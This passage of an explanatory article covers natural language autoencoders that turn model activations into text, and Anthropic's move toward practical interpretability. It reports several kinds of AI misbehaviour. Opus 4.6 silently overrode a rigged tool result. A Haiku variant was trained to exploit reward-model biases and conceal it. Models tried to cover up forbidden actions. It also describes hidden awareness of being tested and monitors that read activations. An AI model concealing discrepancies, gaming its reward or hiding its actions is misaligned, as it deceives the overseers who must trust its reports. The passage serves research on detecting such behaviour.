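The reconstructor learns by gradient descent on this loss. Gradients can't pass through the discrete word choices in the verbaliser's output, so the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions.

The loss does not require readable text, and some early runs produced garbled text that still allowed good reconstructions. The team therefore first trained both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. With this training alone, the models explained 30 to 40 per cent of the variance, and reinforcement learning raised the figure to between 60 and 80 per cent.

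The verbaliser could still have encoded information in the wording of its descriptions rather than in their meaning. To test this, the team paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. This made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in their ordinary meaning. The team also checked the descriptions against information that the activations should contain, such as a user's occupation. Scores on these checks improved during training, though one rose only from 83 to 86 per cent.

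Editing the descriptions can also steer the model. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", and the description of its activation at the end of the first line mentioned this rhyme. The team replaced the words about rabbits with words about mice, ran both descriptions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to Opus's activation. Opus then used the new rhyme about half the time.

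In studies of self-knowledge, a written description can express a relation that separate latents leave open. In one test, the team asked Opus 4.6 to calculate a sum with a code tool, which they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that Opus had worked out the answer beforehand, and an attribution graph supported this. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where Opus gave its answer, so the team thinks Opus registered the discrepancy at that point and had not planned to deceive.

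### An unspoken suspicion in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs to look for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected a test without mentioning it. Given the chance to blackmail an engineer in one scenario, Opus declined and expressed no suspicion in its written reasoning. But one NLA description of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure this more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described the activations at 50 random tokens of each reply and flagged the reply if any description referred to a test. They flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. They flagged more than 5 per cent of replies on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10, Opus never mentioned a test in writing.

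Nobody can directly observe whether Opus believes it is being tested, so the team changed conditions that should affect that belief. Steering Opus towards or away from the idea of being tested changed the rate in the expected direction. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged in all eleven evaluations, though several of the differences could have been due to chance.

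These results are better evidence than a single striking description, but the rate doesn't measure how strongly Opus believes anything, because it depends on how many tokens the team samples. If each description had a 0.1 per cent chance of a false flag, sampling 50 per reply would produce a false flag in about 5 per cent of replies. Some flagged descriptions also refer only to the kind of text, such as "LLM evaluation/benchmark context", which leaves the same ambiguity as Sonnet 4.5's latents.

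### When the description is itself a hallucination

The verbaliser is a language model, and its descriptions can include false claims. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a specific source that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about details, and that claims repeated at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but this effect was too noisy to tell whether an individual claim was true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant throughout training.

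Researchers can check a claim about the text by reading the text, but they cannot check a claim about what the model believes this way. The verbaliser might also infer something the activation doesn't contain. An SAE latent or a linear probe is a much simpler calculation, so it is less able to add information of its own. To test whether NLAs help with hallucination, researchers could compare descriptions for prompts containing known and invented names, then swap activations between the prompts and see whether the descriptions change to match.

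As an alternative, Feng trained a model to write example texts that strongly activate a given direction, in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (November 2026). This evidence is easier to check, because anyone can run the original model on an example and measure the activation. The examples activated 89 per cent of SAE latents that were not used in training. But someone still has to work out what the examples have in common, as with an SAE's top passages.

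NLAs also require a lot of compute. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation would mean generating 5 million tokens. SAEs require less compute, but they produce long lists of active latents that someone has to interpret. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a compromise, an SAE trained on the average activation across a whole message. The researchers gave a small Qwen model a chat in which the assistant wrongly named 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9. The most active latent for the assistant's message was related to incorrect answers in number puzzles, while an ordinary SAE's top latents concerned digits and arithmetic. This is one example from preliminary work. Averaging also discards the position of the error.

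NLAs did better than SAEs in one practical test. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit known biases in the model that scored its replies, and to conceal this. AI agents with an NLA could find the hidden motive without seeing the training data, but SAEs did not reliably help them. The NLA began as a copy of this version of Haiku, so its weights already held some knowledge of the biases.

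### Anthropic's change of priorities

In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away over the past year from its long-term aim of fully explaining how neural networks work. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now focuses on research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into text is proving more practical than fully explaining its mechanisms, which has proved difficult.

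One reason for the change is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led to this behaviour.

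Under the new priorities, tools that give a usable answer about one incident come before a full inventory of features. A tool that traces unwanted behaviour to its cause could also help to explain an invented fact, though Lindsey does not list hallucination among his reasons. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey cautions that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence.
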